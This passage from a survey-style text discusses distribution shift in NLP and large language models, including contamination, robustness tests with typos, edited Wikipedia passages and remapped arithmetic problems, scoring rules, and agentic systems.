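Matching the method to the type of shift works best when the developer can estimate what changed. If only the label proportions have changed, black-box shift estimation can recover the new ones from unlabelled texts. A stronger model makes this estimate more precise, but the developer still needs it. The penalty that Veitch and colleagues tested on MultiNLI likewise helped only when it matched the causal direction of the data. Kumar and Mishra (2025) similarly conclude in their survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models*, that the effect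 of a fix often depends on the particular weakness it addresses.

When the texts change, a better model is usually the safer choice. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* cites evidence that pretraining, larger models, and more fine-tuning data improve robustness. Varied pretraining data may help a model learn from the few training examples that contradict a shortcut. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* notes that pretraining and data augmentation can help with both new domains and adversarial attacks. A developer can therefore benefit from these methods without knowing exactly how the texts will change.

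A model can't learn from pretraining that a client has redefined a label, though, and pretraining doesn't correct the labels in a fine-tuning set. Better data can address both problems. Larson and Leach corrected training labels in RVL-CDIP, which raised one model's accuracy on new sources by more than any robustness method gained on a BOSS test set, although the tasks are too different to compare directly.

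### What to check before choosing

Comparing the old and new label lists and guidelines takes little effort and can reveal new classes and changed definitions before anyone trains a model. The most useful next step is to label a few hundred of the new texts. If the model's "mistakes" are correct under the old guidelines, the labelling rule has changed. Rereading some of the old examples with the highest losses can also show whether their labels are wrong or merely contradict a shortcut the model has learned.

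The best way to pick texts for labelling depends on what the labels are for. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 ways of choosing test examples under five types of shift and found no clear change in their performance across the types. Methods that choose a varied set of examples did well at estimating accuracy. But a varied set may contain too many rare cases, so a developer who wants to know the new label proportions should draw texts at random.

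Simple counts can expose some shortcuts. In one dataset that Kantamneni and colleagues examined, AI-written text was more likely to end in a full stop, and human text was more likely to end in a space. Tallying the last character of each text is enough to find this difference.

If the labels are correct and the model still fails, the developer can fine-tune it on a few of the difficult examples and test it on others like them. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* describes research in which this fixed some failures, which suggests that the original training data had too few examples of that kind. Other failures persisted, and those may require a different model.

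Finally, the developer should compare the candidate methods, including plain fine-tuning and a stronger pretrained model, on labelled texts from the new source. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* reports that information from the test distribution helps in selecting models. Scores on familiar data can favour the wrong model. In BOSS, models that did better on CivilComments did worse on AdvCivil. With 200 labelled texts and an accuracy of about 80%, each score has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The developer could therefore detect a gain like the prompted model's 16 points on sentiment, but not FreeLB's average gain of 0.9 points. When methods are that close, the developer may as well use the cheapest.

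## Do the types still apply to large language models?

Choosing a test by the type of shift works only if the developer knows what data the model was trained on. Car reviews are clearly a shift for a classifier fine-tuned on film reviews. But many people now prompt a large language model that was trained on much of the web and whose makers keep the training data secret. That data probably includes many car reviews, but nobody outside the company can check. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that such broad training has blurred the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data.

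### Can anyone show that a test is new to a model?

The most obvious obstacle is contamination, where the training data contain the test questions and their answers. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that researchers can't rule this out for models with private weights, and describes forms that a search for copied text would miss. For example, a laboratory might base a private genomics test on published case reports. A model trained on those reports may simply recall which gene caused each patient's disease.

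A model can also train on many questions like those in the test without seeing the test itself. *Benchmark Contamination* counts this as contamination too, but in older terminology the test is in-distribution, like the held-out part of a random split. A lack of overlap between the test and the training data is therefore not enough to show a distribution shift.

*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, uses a stricter check based on similarity of meaning. It estimates, with 95% confidence, that the training data of at least 90% of open models overlap with one of its image sets by no more than 5%. Nobody can make the same comparison for a model whose training data are secret.

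Some statistical tools are designed to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given text. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that one of them, LLM Dataset Inference, raises false alarms when the suspect texts and the comparison texts come from different distributions. A researcher would therefore first need unseen texts from the same distribution as a test to check whether the test is new to the model. A second tool was too weak for sets as small as a benchmark, and a third gave only coarse results.

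### How studies get round the problem

Some researchers simply assume a shift. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of robustness in two Llama 2 models and Mixtral. They tested out-of-distribution robustness on 300 product reviews from Flipkart and 100 medical cases from DDXPlus, and said they were assuming that both were out-of-distribution. Hupkes and colleagues would call this an "assumed shift". The assumption is more plausible for the medical cases than for the short product reviews, since such reviews are common on the web.

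The correlation between the two kinds of robustness was neutral in the smaller Llama model, negative in the larger one and positive in Mixtral. However, if the models' training data included these or similar reviews, the results are partly a comparison of adversarial robustness with ordinary accuracy.

Researchers can also test a model on text written after its training ended. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) does this by asking chatbots about emerging news. This ensures that the facts are new, but the reports may otherwise read much like older ones. The test also stops being new for later models that train on the same reports.

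Training a model from scratch is the most certain method. For the June 2026 experiment in *At the Edge of Understanding*, the researchers trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 650 million tokens of TinyStories. The model read one character at a time. Most language models read longer fragments, so a typo could have introduced a second change by altering how the word was split.

The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to count the features active inside the model. When every word contained a typo, one middle layer had nearly 30% more active features than on clean text. They also scored each misspelt text by how unusual it was to the model. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring 30% of texts led to a final loss over 3% lower than fine-tuning on the lowest-scoring 10%.

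This is good evidence that the model processed the typos as something new, and that it learned the most from the most unfamiliar examples. But it can't show how much typos harm a model trained on web text that contains millions of them.

### Passages that editors have changed

Since early 2025, several studies have tested whether changes to the input still cause mistakes in models trained on web-scale data. Many reading-comprehension benchmarks take their passages from Wikipedia. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced these passages with edited versions from Wikipedia's edit history. They kept an edited passage only if the reference answers to at least one of its questions still appeared in the text. The edits included corrections, added detail and vandalism. The study covered 42 models and nine datasets.

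On the full SQuAD sets, BERT and similar fine-tuned models lost at most 1.5% of their overall F1. Wu and colleagues then built a harder set of 234 questions from edits that had made these models fail, and tested newer models on it. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 85.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 87.6% to 73.9%. This selection makes the drops larger than a typical edit would cause. However, the questions were not selected using the newer models, so these models seem to share some weaknesses with the older ones.

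The edits may also have changed some of the right answers. Annotators examined 210 cases where an edit had made a fine-tuned model fail, and found that people could still find the correct answer in 86% of them. If the harder set has a similar share of questions that people can't answer correctly, those questions alone could explain GPT-4o's seven-point loss.

The same doubt applies to the study's largest fall in accuracy, which was on DROP. Averaged over 13 models, accuracy fell by 22% of its original value on DROP, compared with 4% on BoolQ and 5% on HotpotQA. DROP's questions need arithmetic, so editing one number can change the right answer even though the old answer still appears elsewhere in the passage.

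Wu and colleagues acknowledge that contamination may have affected the results for large models. A model's training data may have included the original passage together with its questions. It may also have included the edited passage from a later copy of Wikipedia, in which case the edited passage could be more familiar to the model than the original.

### Arithmetic problems with new numbers

Changing the numbers in an arithmetic problem doesn't leave it with an outdated answer, because a program can recalculate the answer. In June 2026, Barker, Lakha and colleagues changed the numbers in three sets of school problems in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, totalling 72. In the new version, she sells to 30 friends and then a fifth as many, totalling 36.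 The method of solution stays the same, so this is an input shift.

The researchers started with problems that GPT-OSS had solved. A language model wrote each solution as a formula, which had to reproduce the original answer. It then chose new numbers and listed the words to change, and a program made the edits and calculated the new answer. The researchers kept only the problems that passed a series of automatic checks, which for GSM8K was 732 of 1,885.

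| Model | GSM8K, 2,000 original problems | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, new numbers | MultiArith, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 98.8% | 100.0% |

Barker and colleagues report drops of 12 to 26 points on GSM8K. They measure these from 100% because GPT-OSS had solved every original used, but the other models had not. Gemma4 solved only 1,627 of the full 2,000 originals, so it can't have solved more than 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS solved. Even GPT-OSS might not solve all 1,885 again, since some of its successes were probably lucky.

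Comparing the first two columns of the table isn't fair either, because the selection removed problems that GPT-OSS had found too hard. This is presumably why Gemma4 scored higher on MAWPS with the new numbers than on the full original set (94.5%). These models failed on 12% to 26% of the altered GSM8K problems, but we don't know how many of those failures the new numbers caused, because we don't have each model's score on the unchanged versions of the same 732 problems.

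### Typos, transcripts and mistaken questions

The June 2026 experiments with typos also included larger models, which answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU.

| Model | Clean questions | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

These are large losses for one misspelt word in twenty. GPT-4o mini lost seven points at this level but only another six when 75% of words were misspelt. One possible reason is that a model stops recalling a memorised question once its wording changes. The effects were similar but somewhat smaller on a version of MMLU designed to avoid contamination, so memorisation probably explains part of the loss.

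Other recent tests have had mixed results. In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues also found large losses for GPT-5.4, with maths the most affected task and yes-or-no reading questions the least. In October, *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reported that six models lost only 0.9 to 4.0 points even with heavy typing mistakes in French. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their probabilities were not necessarily less affected. A developer who relies on a confidence threshold could therefore have trouble even when accuracy barely changes.

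Accuracy on clean text was again a poor predictor of robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (July 2026) found that Qwen2-7B had the highest clean accuracy of 41 models on one set of requests, but typos reduced its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they reduced Qwen2.5-7B's. The study also found that converting the requests to lower case did not change the scores of any of the 28 models with reasonable accuracy. The requests were probably already in lower case, so there was no shift to measure.

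Speech recognition produces a more natural kind of noise. *At the Edge of Understanding* reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the right answer to 60.0% of questions about clean SQuAD passages and 49.5% of questions about transcripts of the same passages read aloud. Fine-tuning the model to process transcripts more like clean text raised its score on the transcripts to 58.3%. But the training mostly made the model better at the task in general, since its score on clean passages also rose, to 67.9%, and the gap shrank only from 10.5 points to 9.6.

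The largest drop was on questions about the news. In May 2026, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* reported that four leading models answered 88% to 96% of well-formed questions correctly. When the questions contained errors, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%, barely better than guessing among six options. The models could find the right facts, but GPT-5 in particular handled misleading questions poorly.

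Newer models have replaced several of those tested, so the exact losses are out of date. Still, broad training had clearly not made input changes harmless by 2026.

### Naming the reference distribution

Some researchers would keep the old types and require anyone who reports a shift to name the distribution the data shifted from. Kumar and Mishra still explain out-of-distribution failures in language models by covariate shift and concept shift. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, specify that distribution by defining an input as out-of-distribution with respect to a particular training stage. A coding request in an odd format may be typical of the pretraining data but unlike anything in the instruction data. A model that fails on such a request probably needs more training on instructions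 rather than more knowledge of code.

This works best when researchers control one of the stages, as Seegmiller and Preum did when they measured shifts between sets of fine-tuning prompts. When a model's training data is secret, researchers can only guess whether test data is new relative to pretraining.

The distribution of prompts that a benchmark should represent also needs to be specified. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, note that it is usually unclear. Reweighting the prompts in four benchmarks changed scores by up to 10% and model rankings by up to five places. A benchmark made mostly of maths problems will favour a model that is good at maths, even if the user mainly wants help with writing. Such a mismatch is a familiar sub-population shift, in which only the mix of prompts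 changes.

Researchers could test this position on a model with fully public training data. If the model handled inputs equally well whether or not similar ones appeared in any stage of its training, naming the stage would be of little use. The TinyStories results mildly support naming it, because the texts that seemed most unfamiliar were also the most useful for fine-tuning.

### Including the scoring rule

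*From Approximation to Emergence*, the theory text from July 2026, treats the format and the scoring rule as part of the test distribution:

Q_eval = Q_prompt × Q_format × Q_score

On this view, replacing a human judge with a language model is a distribution shift even if the prompts stay the same. Wu and colleagues' study shows why the scoring rule matters. They scored their fine-tuned models by F1, but because chatbots tend to answer in full sentences, they counted a chatbot's answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the reply "It is Paris" gets an F1 of only 50 but is correct under the second rule. That rule also wrongly accepts "either Lyon or Paris".

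The formula is only schematic. Taken literally, it makes the scoring rule independent of the prompt, but benchmarks often grade maths by exact match and essays by a judge. Changing the scoring rule also closely resembles a labelling-rule shift, since the same answer to the same question goes from wrong to right. Researchers can check how much the scoring rule matters by saving the models' answers and scoring them again under another rule. If the rankings and the size of the drops barely changed, they could treat the scoring rule as a detail of measurement.

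The book's point about interaction is harder to fit into the old scheme. A chatbot's answers influence what people ask next, and developers may train later models on those conversations. The distribution in use then depends on the model, whereas the old types compare two distributions that exist independently of it. To test whether this matters, a company could randomly assign users to two models and compare their prompts after a few months. If the prompts were alike, the old types would still be adequate.

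### Do agents change the problem?

In their May 2026 position paper, Wang and colleagues argue that systems that can search and use tools change the problem itself. Robust training and domain adaptation both respond to a shift by adjusting the model, and some inputs are beyond any such adjustment. Let Θ be the parameter settings that developers could reach in practice. The inputs they could make the model handle are

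R(Θ) = {x : E[L(f_θ(x), y)] ≤ ε for some θ in Θ}

where L is the loss and ε is the highest average loss the developer will accept. A question about yesterday's election lies outside this set if the result appears in none of the data available for adjusting the model. A system that can look up the result can answer it.

Wang and colleagues admit that adding outside resources enlarges the set by definition. Their more substantial claim, that some inputs lie outside R(Θ), depends on what counts as reachable "in practice", which they deliberately define loosely. The claim is convincing for missing facts but less so for their other example, exact arithmetic with long numbers, where they rely mainly on experiments from 2023. Models that write out their working may do much better.

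The paper calls a system "agentic" only if it meets four conditions. The system must diagnose how an input is unfamiliar, choose between responses, be able to use something outside the model, and check its answer and try again if necessary. At least one of the responses must update the model's parameters, which excludes many systems that only search and use tools. The paper answers seven objections and concedes two, at least in part: agents bring new failures, such as retrieving the wrong document, and they can't replace everything that developers do during training.

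The old types can still describe much of the effect of a search. Adding a current news report to the question "Who is the prime minister?" determines the answer, just as adding the date would, so a labelling-rule shift becomes an input shift. But search creates a new difficulty because the system selects part of its own input. Two agents may read different pages in response to the same question, so researchers need to record what each one retrieved before they can say which texts changed.

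The paper reports no experiments. Its case would be much weaker if a system that always searched did as well as one that first diagnosed the shift and then chose a response. It would also be weaker if an ordinary model did as well with the right documents in its prompt. The news questions would make a good test, since GPT-5 scored 19% on the ones that contained errors, and an agent that checks its answers should catch many of those errors.
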